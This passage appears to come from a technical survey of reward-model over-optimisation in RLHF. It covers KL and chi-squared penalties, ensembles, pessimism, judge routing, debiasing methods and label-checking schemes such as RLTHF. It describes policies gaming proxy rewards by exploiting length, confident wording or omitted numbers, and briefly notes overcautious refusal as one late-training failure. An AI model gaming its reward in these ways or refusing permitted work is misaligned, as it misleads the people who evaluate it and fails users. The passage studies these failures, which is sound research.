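Later experiments found larger benefits, but they compared the penalty with unpenalised training that ran too long. In the language-model experiment in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), the starting policy had a gold reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) found that a penalty weight of 0.2 stopped the decline but significantly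 reduced the gold reward achieved. Stopping the unpenalised training at its peak might have worked as well as the penalty, so neither result contradicts Gao and colleagues.

A team can estimate the effect of a penalty weight before training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that the best policy's gain on any trusted measure *g*, such as human ratings, equals a covariance over the starting policy's answers:

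$$\mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\ \frac{e^{r/\lambda}}{E[e^{r/\lambda}]}\right)$$

The team would sample answers from the starting policy, score them with the reward model and with the trusted measure, and try different values of λ. But the estimate can miss rare failures. In the three-answer example, a sample of 50 answers would have a 60% chance of containing no bad answer, which would suggest that a penalty is unnecessary. In the paper's experiments on safety and summarisation, best-of-*n* came close to the theoretical limit on reward at each KL divergence, while policies trained with PPO and DPO fell well short of it.

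### The chi-squared penalty

If an answer becomes 1,000 times as likely, the KL penalty counts this as log 1,000, or 6.9. The chi-squared divergence counts it as 999. Laidlaw and colleagues propose it because the worst errors tend to be on answers that the starting policy almost never gives. Their objective, in the form that applies to single answers, is

$$E_\pi[r] - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = E_\pi\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} - 1\right], \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

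Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward on the starting policy's answers, and ρ is its correlation with the true reward on the same answers. A better proxy therefore needs a weaker penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the gain in true reward, measured in standard deviations of the true reward:

$$\text{true gain} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

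In the three-answer example, σ is 0.52 and ρ is 0.83, so λ should be 0.29. The best policy under the chi-squared penalty is about 0.7 nats from the starting policy. It gives the bad answer 5.6% of the time and has an expected true reward of 0.89. At the same distance, the KL-penalised policy gives the bad answer 18% of the time and has an expected true reward of 0.58. The theorem guarantees that the chi-squared policy gains at least 0.29 over the starting policy, and its actual gain is 0.40.

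The measured advantage of the chi-squared penalty over the KL penalty is much smaller. In the language-model experiment, which used a larger reward model to supply the gold reward, Laidlaw and colleagues reported medians over five runs at each penalty's best weight. The medians were 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL, a difference of 0.13, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. The chi-squared runs were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Choosing the best weight required the gold reward, and the theoretical formula for λ requires ρ, so a real team would need some human ratings to use either method.

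### Stopping at a target

Another approach is to raise the reward only to the level at which it stops being useful. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call this level a proxy point. Their most successful method keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting policy while requiring the average of each reward *rᵢ* to equal its target θᵢ:

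$$\min_\pi\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\pi[r_i] = \theta_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

During training, each reward has a weight that rises while the reward's average is below its target and falls while it is above. The weight can become negative, and the policy is then penalised for increasing that reward further.

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. They used two rewards, one for similarity to a reference reply and one for matching its intent. They used other automatic measures of text quality as a substitute for human judgement. Measured quality rose and then fell as either reward increased. The pair of reward values that gave the best quality differed from the values at which quality peaked for each reward separately, because the rewards were correlated and raising one affected the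 other.

The method beat ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, and its results held up better when training ran three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too low gave quick early progress but lower final quality, while setting them 10% too high brought back over-optimisation. A simple cap, which maximised the combined reward while keeping each part below its limit, did less well, probably because training was less stable.

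Finding the targets took ten training runs with repeated quality measurements, although a later variant searched for them within a single run. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that every version needs some access to the true objective. If human judgement were that objective, each measurement would require a new round of labelling.

### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. Coste and colleagues compared three rules for *k* models with scores *r*₁ to *r*ₖ:

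$$\text{mean: } \bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i \qquad \text{lowest: } \min_i r_i \qquad \text{variance-reduced: } \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2$$

The last two are more cautious, because one model's inflated score is not enough to give an answer a high combined score. Both require the models to share a zero point on each prompt, which Bradley–Terry training does not ensure. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training loss that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero.

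Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 1.4 billion, and ensembles of five proxies. The proxies in an ensemble shared the same pretrained network and labels, and differed only in the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In half the experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

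The tests used 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-*n* sampling with up to 12,500 answers. Ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over a single proxy when the labels were correct, and by about 75% when a quarter were wrong. There was no over-optimisation when answers were scored by the ensemble's lowest score or by its mean minus a variance penalty, but the mean alone led to over-optimisation with the noisy labels.

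Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Combining them with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of gold reward, whereas a single proxy needed a weight 20 times as large. Four proxies did about as well as five, and ensembles still helped when the proxies were nearly as large as the policy.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human labels. They compared ensembles whose five members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles that shared one pretraining run, as Coste and colleagues' did. On Reddit summaries, with 3-billion-parameter reward models and best-of-*n* sampling, a larger reward model judged how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy:

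| Used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

The cautious rules rarely did better than the mean. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores eventually fell for many of the single reward models and the ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining. For ensembles whose members had different pretraining, the scores fell only at the smallest member size tested. But the larger model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data, showed more over-optimisation.

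All members of an ensemble could also reward the same flaw. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to write factually consistent summaries, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, whether the reward came from any single member or from the ensemble.

### Why an ensemble can agree on a mistake

Suppose annotators slightly favour long answers, and five reward models learn from their labels. Every model must reward length to predict those labels well. Because this preference is correct according to the labels, varying the random seed won't make the models' scores disagree about it.

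In this invented example, the third model has a fault of its own and all five overrate padding by about 2 points:

| Answer | True reward | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise and correct | 1 | 1.2, 0.7, 1.0, 1.4, 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.96 |
| Off topic | −1 | −1.2, −0.9, 4.5, −1.1, −1.3 | 0.0 | −1.3 | −2.54 |
| Correct but padded | 0 | 2.1, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.98 |

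On its own, the third model would choose the off-topic answer, and all three rules prevent this. But they still choose the padded answer over the concise one. The variance-reduced score barely changes because the models agree closely.

The variance between models measures only their independent errors, so a larger ensemble becomes more consistent without becoming less biased.

The two studies may differ partly because reversing labels at random adds errors that favour no particular feature, whereas human labels can contain consistent preferences for length or copying. Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data.

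### Pessimism where data are thin

Ensembles also take memory and computing time, which has led researchers to look for cheaper measures of uncertainty, as in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024). One option is to calculate how well the labels determine each score. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) recommends pessimism, which marks down answers unlike those in the preference data. When the score is a weighted sum of features, a standard pessimistic score is

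$$\hat w\cdot\phi \;-\; c\,\sqrt{\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}$$

φ lists the differences in features between the answer and a reference answer, ŵ contains the estimated weights, and Σ measures the uncertainty in those weights. The square root is the standard error of the score, and *c* sets how cautious the scoring is. If few labelled pairs differed in a feature, its weight is uncertain, and answers that rely on it receive a larger penalty.

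*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) similarly seeks the policy that does best against an adversarially chosen reward model. Taking the lowest score in an ensemble is a rough version of this, with the choice limited to only five reward models.

Pessimism works only to the extent that its assumptions about the form of the score are correct. In the earlier invented example about length, no annotator has judged an answer longer than 300 words, yet subtracting two standard errors lowers the linear rule's prediction for the 1,200-word answer only from 98% to 97%.

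### Asking a stronger judge

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* uses a similar measure of uncertainty to decide when to consult another model. Its 8-billion-parameter reward model reads both answers together and estimates the margin directly, which avoids the problem of arbitrary zero points. It also computes

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}$$

where φ now comes from the network's internal representation of the pair. If *u* exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before giving a verdict. A small margin may reflect disagreement between people, which a stronger judge cannot settle, whereas a high *u* means that the pair is unlike the training data.

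The reward model learned from 6,766 human-labelled pairs. The table shows its accuracy on RM-Bench, where the hard pairs give the worse answer the more elaborate style:

| Pairs sent to the judge | All pairs | Hard pairs | Hard pairs, if sent at random | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 44.9% | – | 9 min |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 49.2% | 48.0% | 19 min |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 56.9% | 54.0% | 37 min |
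| 44.1% | 81.9% | 65.3% | 59.1% | 50 min |
| All | 88.1% | 78.9% | – | 94 min |

Sending 44% of the pairs to the judge achieved about 70% of the possible gain in accuracy in roughly half the running time. On the hard pairs, however, choosing which to send by uncertainty was little better than choosing at random until the judge handled a large share. The reward model was evidently wrong about many of these pairs without being uncertain, as expected if it had learned to favour the style.

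The gains in policy training were modest. The starting policy's win rate was 24.5% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts for which a language model grades the responses. Training with the reward model alone raised the win rate to 28.1%. Sending the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs to the judge raised it to 29.8% and took about 21,000 judge calls, while sending a similar number of randomly chosen pairs raised it to 28.5%. Differences this small could partly be due to chance.

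### Which restraints carry over to annotation

The KL and chi-squared penalties depend on how training has changed the probability of an answer. That doesn't show which of two existing answers is better, so these penalties are suited to policy training. The targets of Moskovitz and colleagues apply to a policy's average reward, so they can't be used directly to judge a single pair of answers either. All three can still help annotation indirectly by keeping the policy's answers closer to those the reward model was trained on.

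Ensembles, pessimism and routing can all work on fixed pairs if they use margins instead of raw scores. In the invented ensemble, the five margins for the off-topic answer over the concise one are −2.4, −1.6, 3.5, −2.5 and −2.0. One model disagrees sharply with the rest, so a team could send this pair to a person. The margins for the padded answer over the concise one are 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1. A rule that accepts labels whenever all five models agree would accept the wrong label for this pair.

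Cautious scores can also do harm if a team uses them to choose the winner of a pair. Suppose an unusual, excellent answer has a mean score of 2.0 and a variance of 3, and a familiar, mediocre one has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.2. Subtracting half the variance leaves 0.5 and 0.9, so the mediocre answer wins. In policy training, this caution only means a missed improvement, but in a preference dataset it creates a wrong label. A reward model trained on many such labels would learn to score unusual answers too low. It is safer to compare the mean scores and use the variance only to decide whether the pair needs another judge.

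## Can spurious features be removed from a reward model?

An ensemble cannot correct a mistake that all its members learned from the same labels, so researchers have also tried to remove the mistake. Their methods can make a reward model depend much less on a known feature such as length, and several have produced better policies. But a policy trained on the corrected scores may exaggerate another feature, or get worse because the removed feature carried useful information. The usual tests of a reward model cannot show whether either has happened.

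### Separating length from quality

One approach uses a separate part of the reward model to capture the effect of length, then discards that part. *Loose lips sink ships* combines a large reward model with a small one to predict the labels. The small model absorbs much of the effect of length, and the policy is trained on the large model alone. According to Lamparth and colleagues, human judges preferred this policy to an ordinary one in 57% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win.

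ODIN, a method from 2024, uses a single network with two output heads. Training pushes one head's scores to correlate with length and the other's to be uncorrelated with it, and only the second head is used to train the policy. The second head's correlation with length fell almost to zero on held-out pairs, and policies trained with it did better than ordinary ones at the same answer length.

Making a head's scores uncorrelated with length can remove too much. In the earlier case, where a worked example always added 100 words, such a head could not reward the worked example either. A later study found that ODIN more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. The same study restored the length head, with a weight that depends on the prompt. A language model judge preferred the resulting policy to an ordinary one 37% of the time and the ordinary one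 28% of the time. With the study's own version of ODIN, the judge preferred the ODIN policy 28% of the time and the ordinary one 31% of the time.

### Adding pairs that break the correlation

Another approach, RRM (2025), changes the training data by adding pairs that include answers written for other prompts. It labels these pairs by rule. An answer to the actual prompt beats an answer to a different one, and two answers to different prompts tie. A long, polished answer to the wrong question now loses to a short answer to the right one, so length and polish predict the winner less well. Lamparth and colleagues report that training a policy on RRM's scores raised its length-adjusted win rate from 33% to 52% on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to grade answers to user prompts. The policy's answers also became shorter. However, the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning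 questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use ties that target a chosen feature. Each tie consists of two answers that are equally good but differ in the spurious feature, and each answer is equally likely to be the labelled winner. If *m* is the margin between them, the average loss is

$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\right]$$

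The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the margin *m* (the difference between the two answers' rewards) is zero. Its slope is ½ tanh(*m*/2), so a tie changes the model only if the model already scores one answer higher than the other.

The invented reward model adds 0.405 for every 100 words, so padding an answer with 100 useless words gives a margin of 0.405 and a slope of only 0.10. With 1,000 useless words, the margin is 4.05, the loss is 2.04 and the slope is 0.48, so this second tie does much more to correct the model. Moya and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a team that can see only the margins should choose the ties with the largest ones. Guided annotation that looks for near-ties does the opposite. Choosing large margins works here because the team already knows that the two answers are equally good, so a large margin must be a mistake.

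They tested this with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained with DPO, whose implicit reward supplied the margins. In one task, the model recommended one of two hotels. The better hotel depended on price, distance and star rating, but seven irrelevant fields, such as the building's age, also predicted it in the training data. The test data reversed that correlation. In another task, the safer of two answers was always better, and in training it usually contained more emojis.

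| Training data | Hotels, reversed correlation | Emojis, reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| With 500 random ties | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| With the 500 ties that had the largest margins | 92.1% | 68.4% |

On the hotel task, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. But Moya and colleagues built these tasks so that they could create exact ties by replacing fields or deleting emojis. They acknowledge that they do not solve the problem of making reliable ties from natural answers. Shortening an explanation without changing its quality is much harder than deleting an emoji.

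### Causal representations

A third group of methods changes the network's internal representation. A causal reward model from 2025 penalises differences between the representations of answers that differ in a specified feature, such as length. On film and restaurant reviews, one version weakened the policy's spurious associations between concepts and sentiment and improved its accuracy on sentiment. Another version lowered accuracy on film reviews by up to 21 points, though Lamparth and colleagues note that a failed training run could explain this.

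Developers must name the feature in advance to use that penalty. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a method meant to avoid this requirement. An encoder splits the representation of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. The reward head sees only the causal part, and a penalty limits how much information that part can hold. A decoder must be able to rebuild the original representation from both parts, which discourages the encoder from discarding information.

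An adversary is trained to predict the human labels from the non-causal part of the encoder's output. Its gradient is reversed before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to make those predictions less accurate. Yang and colleagues report that their method produced more accurate reward models and better policies than existing methods on both mathematics and dialogue, with less sensitivity to length and sycophancy.

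It is not obvious why this objective should put length in the non-causal part. If longer answers win more often, length helps to predict the labels. The adversary could then use any length information in the non-causal part to predict them, so training would push the encoder to move that information into the causal part. The limit on information may counteract this, but we cannot tell from the labels alone that length is not a cause of preference.

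### Removing one feature

*Reward Bias Substitution* examines what happens to a policy after such a correction. Lamparth and colleagues list the features of interest, such as length, confidence and sycophancy, then approximate the reward model's scores on the audit distribution by a weighted sum of them. The weights that fit best are the model's linear reliance on each feature:

$$g = \left(E[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]\right)^{-1}E[\Phi\, r]$$

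Here Φ is the list of feature values for an answer, *r* is its proxy reward, and the averages run over the audit distribution. To remove feature *i*, they subtract its contribution from every score:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

If the scores rise by 0.405 for every 100 words, the correction subtracts that amount for every 100 words. Refitting the weights on the same answers then gives exactly zero for length and leaves the other weights unchanged. A test on those answers is therefore certain to show no length bias, whatever happens when a policy trains on the corrected scores.

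To see what does happen, we compare a policy optimised for the original scores with one optimised for the corrected scores. The outcome depends on how the true reward changes and whether the average of any other spurious feature changes:

| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
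| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

These labels are somewhat stricter than their names suggest, because any change in another spurious feature counts, even a decrease. A length correction that improved answers and also made them less sycophantic would be a "contaminated" success.

Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because the feature carried real information about quality. A team can tell which by subtracting different fractions of the feature's contribution. If some fraction gives a better policy than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature was probably useful.

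The result of removing a feature can also depend on the audit distribution. In a constructed case where the effect of length is curved, Lamparth and colleagues shifted the average length of the audit answers down by 1.5 standard deviations. The estimated weight on length changed from 1.0 to −1.4, so the correction meant to remove the effect of length increased the reward for it instead.

### Why audit scores cannot tell the outcomes apart

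An example adapted from the paper's proof shows the difficulty. We measure the length, confidence and accuracy of each answer in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. The true reward is accuracy, but the proxy adds all three. The three features are uncorrelated on the audit distribution, so each has a weight of 1, and removing length leaves confidence plus accuracy.

Suppose the features are normally distributed in the starting policy's answers. Optimising a score with a KL penalty of weight λ then shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the score, divided by λ. If λ is 1, removing length from the score changes every other feature's average by minus its correlation with length. The result depends on which starting policy we train:

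| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the harmful case, the starting policy's longer answers are less confident and slightly more accurate. Once the score no longer rewards length, the policy's answers become shorter, more confident and less accurate.

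All four rows use the same reward model, correction and audit answers, so any score computed from these must be the same in every row, whether it measures accuracy, calibration or correlation with length. This would hold even if the testers knew the true reward of every audit answer. Adding more features or answers to the audit set does not help, because the outcome depends on how features occur together in the answers of a policy that the audit never samples. RewardBench and RM-Bench have the same limitation because they test reward models on fixed answers.

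Rankings also don't reflect changes in the scale of the scores. In the example, removing length reduces the standard deviation of the audit scores from 1.73 to 1.41. The KL penalty then acts as if its weight were 22% larger, which changes the policy even where the order of the answers stays the same.

Audit scores can still be informative, although the theorem shows that they cannot guarantee success. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models trained on labels with different amounts of noise. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of best-of-*n* answers and 0.61 with that of policies trained with PPO. The proof also applies only when the audit answers differ from the starting policy's own. If they come from that policy, a team can reweight them to estimate the effect of optimisation, as with the covariance formula for KL penalties, but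 the estimate will again be poor for answers that the policy rarely gives.

To tell the outcomes apart, one can optimise a policy against each version of the reward model, then measure the true reward and all the listed features on the two policies' answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is sufficient, and the proof is short because those measurements define the outcomes. In practice, someone has to judge the new answers, and a feature missing from the list can still change unnoticed. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and testing on two starting policies from different families. Best-of-*n* sampling can be used instead of a full training run.

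### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in an ordinary training run. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward model. They used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and trained four policies with different random seeds at each setting.

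They then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. For each trivia question, the policy gave an answer and the probability that it was right.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
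| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |

Training without a penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. Stated confidence also became a worse predictor of which answers were correct. A team that checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. How often policies abandoned correct answers when a user objected showed no clear trend.

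Lamparth and colleagues class the largest length penalty as harmful substitution. They suggest that reward models tend to favour confident wording and that a length penalty discourages qualifications. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence of harm. Confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so lost accuracy accounts for most of the growing gap between them. The researchers did not test whether the reward for confident wording caused the rise in confidence. The size of the fall in accuracy is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for final accuracy. The experiment used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

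In another group's experiment with a length penalty, which Lamparth and colleagues also discuss, quality still declined late in training, but this time the remaining fault was overcautious refusal. If substitution explains both results, it is hard to predict which feature a policy will exploit instead.

### Published methods under selection

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published corrections for length with best-of-64 sampling. One, which they call calibration, fits a smooth curve to scores and lengths across all prompts, then subtracts the curve. The other finds a direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates long answers from short ones, and removes it. (Three of the paper's authors helped to develop this second method.)

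On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when the researchers pooled answers from all prompts. But best-of-*n* only compares answers to the same prompt, so the table shows the average correlation within prompts. It also shows how often, after adjusting for length, the answers chosen with each correction beat those chosen without it.

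| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after calibration | Wins after calibration | Wins after removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.17 | 0.05 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.06 | −0.10 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

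Calibration made all three Skywork models favour shorter answers within a prompt, and in two of them this preference was stronger than the original one for longer answers. Removing the direction improved the choices of four of the five models but worsened those of the fifth, which had already slightly favoured short answers. Most of these effects are small. The researchers also used a standard calibration strength for every model, so tuning it for each one might improve the results.

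They then surveyed 30 papers on reducing bias in preference learning. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two comes from the best-of-64 tests. Twelve others reported better policies but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on a policy's quality. None of the 30 had the evidence to establish a clean success, and none measured confidence in the trained policy's answers.

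The twelve favourable results are still real improvements on the measures used, and a team may reasonably accept a little more confidence in exchange for much less padding. The risk is that the measure of quality does not detect the damage, as happened with MMLU.

### Fixed and drifting annotation pools

Developers of debiasing methods can also point out that some uses of a reward model involve no optimisation. Suppose a team wants to correct a reward model before using it to check the labels on 50,000 pairs of existing answers. No policy will be optimised against the new scores, so the team can audit the correction on those same pairs. People can label a random sample of them, and the team can compare the reward model's accuracy on that sample before and after the correction to see whether it helped. If removing the effect of length made the model rely more on how confident an answer sounds,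 any resulting mistakes in the sample would lower the measured accuracy.

For such a pool, measurably reducing a known bias may be all the team needs. However, the team should measure the bias within pairs, because calibration looked successful only when the researchers combined answers from different prompts. A random sample can also miss rare problems.

The pool starts to drift once scores influence which answers enter it. This happens when a team trains a policy on the first round of labels and collects the next round from that policy, or when it samples many answers to each prompt and keeps only the highest-scoring ones for annotation. The pool also drifts if the team switches the language model that writes the answers, even without any optimisation. This last case is the one in the theorem, where changing only the starting policy changes the outcome.

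Each time the source of the answers in a pool changes, the pool needs a new human-labelled sample, with length, confidence and sycophancy measured on the new answers. Even if the pool is fixed, results from it don't guarantee anything about a policy later trained on its labels, because that policy will produce its own answers.

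## Can reward scores show which labels need a human check?

Reward scores can help people find wrong labels, because labels with small or negative margins tend to be wrong more often than the rest. But if a reward model has learned a mistake from its training labels, the labels containing that mistake get large margins and look correct. The experiments with the best results used labels that a model had written or revised, so they are weak evidence of how score-guided checking would work with human annotators.

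### Sorting labels by margin

Xu and colleagues tested the idea most fully with RLTHF (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), a method that sorts a language model's labels by reward margin, then keeps, flips or rechecks them. GPT-4o supplied the first labels in the main experiments.

The thresholds come from the curve of sorted margins, which falls steeply, levels off and then falls steeply again. Labels above the upper bend, called the elbow, are mostly right, and labels below the lower bend, called the knee, are most often wrong. The "reflection point" is the elbow's margin with its sign reversed. The team flips the labels below that point, and people label pairs starting from there.

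The team then trains a new reward model on the human labels and on the machine labels above the knee, leaving out those just above it because many are still wrong. This excluded margin, the "back-off", shrinks in later rounds as the labels become cleaner. Each human label appears four times in the training data so that the far more numerous machine labels do not outweigh the human ones. After training, the team sorts all the pairs again.

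To save effort, Xu and colleagues ran these rounds on a random quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the whole of it. They used HH-RLHF, with 161,000 training pairs, and TL;DR, with 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. The table shows how often reward models trained at each stage picked the winner in separate test pairs:

| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
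| GPT-4o's labels | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| After human labels for 6% (HH-RLHF) or 7% (TL;DR) of the dataset | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Whole dataset, as labelled by the final reward model | 91.8% | 89.6% |

These percentages amount to about 9,700 human labels for HH-RLHF and 6,500 for TL;DR. All of these labels fall within a quarter of the data, so they cover roughly 25% of the pairs that RLTHF sorted.

Per human label, RLTHF raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as labelling random pairs on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. It isn't clear how much of this came from choosing the right pairs. The table below gives reward model accuracy before the first round and after the fifth, with first labels from the cheaper GPT-4o mini:

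| Version of the method | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Before any rounds | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, but no repetition or back-off | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Five rounds of sorting and retraining without human labels achieved almost nothing. Adding human labels to the selected pairs also achieved almost nothing until the team repeated those labels and removed doubtful machine labels. Xu and colleagues do not mention either step when describing the random baseline, so it may have performed poorly partly because it lacked them.

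They also trained policies with 3 billion parameters on the different labels, using DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each policy's answers with those of the starting policy on about 4,000 test prompts:

| Labels used to train the policy | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with some random pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
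| "Human" labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF did slightly better than having humans label every pair, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its cleaner training data. With 4,000 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so chance could explain part of a two-point lead.

### What counted as a human label

Where RLTHF required a human label, these experiments used one from the public dataset instead of collecting a new one. Xu and colleagues had already changed many of those labels. According to an appendix, they trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped every label to which it gave a negative margin. This reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They treated the revised labels as the truth in all the experiments.

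After this step, every label agrees with that reward model's ranking of the pair. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well RLTHF recovered one reward model's rankings from a limited number of look-ups. A model that matched every revised label in HH-RLHF would match only 75% of people's original choices.

The revision also made the task easier than it would be with real annotators, because it removed the labels that are hardest for a reward model to fit. These labels are common among the pairs that RLTHF sends to people. Real annotators often disagree about such pairs, and RLTHF would repeat each of their mistakes four times. Xu and colleagues say they flipped the labels for a similar reason, because the mistakes in public data get mixed up with the hard pairs and spread through later rounds. They expect annotators with less work to make fewer mistakes, but they did not test this.

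Flipping may still have improved the labels overall. Policies trained on the revised labels had a higher win rate than those trained on the original labels, by 55.7% to 51.0% on HH-RLHF and 60.2% to 59.4% on TL;DR, though the second difference is small enough to be chance. The labels could also improve overall even if many of the flips were wrong. If the reward model favoured length as strongly as those that Singhal and colleagues studied, flipping would build that preference into the labels treated as ground truth.

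The win rates are better evidence for RLTHF than the accuracy figures are, because Claude's judgements did not depend on the revised labels. But the win rates show only that one language model rated the resulting policies favourably.

### Using checked labels to find confident mistakes

*Skywork-Reward-V2* used annotators. It started with 40 million public preference pairs, most of them containing text written by language models, and aimed to find the pairs with trustworthy labels.

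The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. In each round, annotators checked some of the labels under a strict protocol, and language models labelled a larger set. The developers trained a reward model on the language models' labels and tested it on the human-checked ones. For each human-checked pair the reward model got wrong, they retrieved the eight most similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For each pair it got right with predicted probability *p*, they retrieved 8(1 − *p*) pairs, rounded up, which is four pairs at 60% and one at 95%. Language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples.

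This search can find mistakes that RLTHF would accept. If the reward model assigns 99% probability to the wrong answer, a rule based on margins treats the pair as safe. In this search, the human label exposes the mistake, which is then used to find similar ones. But the search can find only the kinds of mistake that occur among the human-checked pairs. Annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those with no clear winner, so the search could easily miss mistakes on matters of taste.

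The second stage handled the remaining tens of millions of pairs without annotators. A pair kept its existing label if the best reward model from the first stage gave the labelled winner a probability above 0.5. The paper calls this confidence, although a margin of 0.01 was enough for a pair to keep its label. Language models judged the pairs that failed this test.

The developers also trained a "gold" reward model only on human-checked labels. To pass a further filter, a label had to agree with the gold model and with either the language models or the other reward model. About 5 million pairs passed without new labelling. In total, the developers kept 26 million pairs and rejected 14 million. They later reused some of the rejected pairs with the labels flipped.

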